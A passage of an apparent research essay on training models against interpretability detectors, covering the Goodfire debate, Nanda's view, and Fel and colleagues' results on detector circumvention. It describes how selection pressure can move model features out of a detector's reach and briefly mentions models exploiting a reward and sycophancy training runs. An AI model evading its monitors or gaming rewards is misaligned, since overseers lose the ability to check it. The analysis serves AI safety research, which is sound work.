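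Much of the disagreement concerns what companies would do with the methods. Nanda wrote partly in response to criticism of Goodfire, whose *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI* (2026) sets out the aim of using interpretability to see what a model would learn from each piece of data and then changing it. One reader objected to selling such methods to frontier companies because he thought interpretability should remain a held-out test of alignment. Another feared that companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it damages detectors. Nanda thought frontier companies were unlikely to adopt these methods soon because changing their training systems would be difficult. A reader disagreed, estimating that the work would take a few days at most.

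A comment quoted in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* predicts that selection pressure will move into whatever parts of a model people don't understand. The background's movement under a fixed penalty is a small example. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes the middle position that the real danger is training on every reliable method and leaving none for checking. For an attribution penalty, this would mean keeping some counterfactual pairs, and preferably a different kind of detector, out of every training decision, including the choice of $\lambda$, because even that use would weaken them as a test.

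Fel and colleagues accept that circumvention happens but don't think it rules the approach out. They argue that circumvention follows predictably from the loss, and that when a feature moves to a new direction, a refitted detector can detect the move. They add that ordinary training already puts indirect pressure on detectors, for instance when developers adjust a reward after noticing that a model has exploited it. This is a good argument for measuring the effects, but a weaker one for relying on detectors to catch them, because the researchers don't claim to have found every way a feature can escape, and when the encoder removes a feature, a refitted detector finds nothing at that layer.

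They also leave open whether their largely favourable results would hold for frontier models and long training runs. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and their best-documented sycophancy run lasted 975 steps. Features move gradually during training, so a detector that works after a short run could fail in a longer one.
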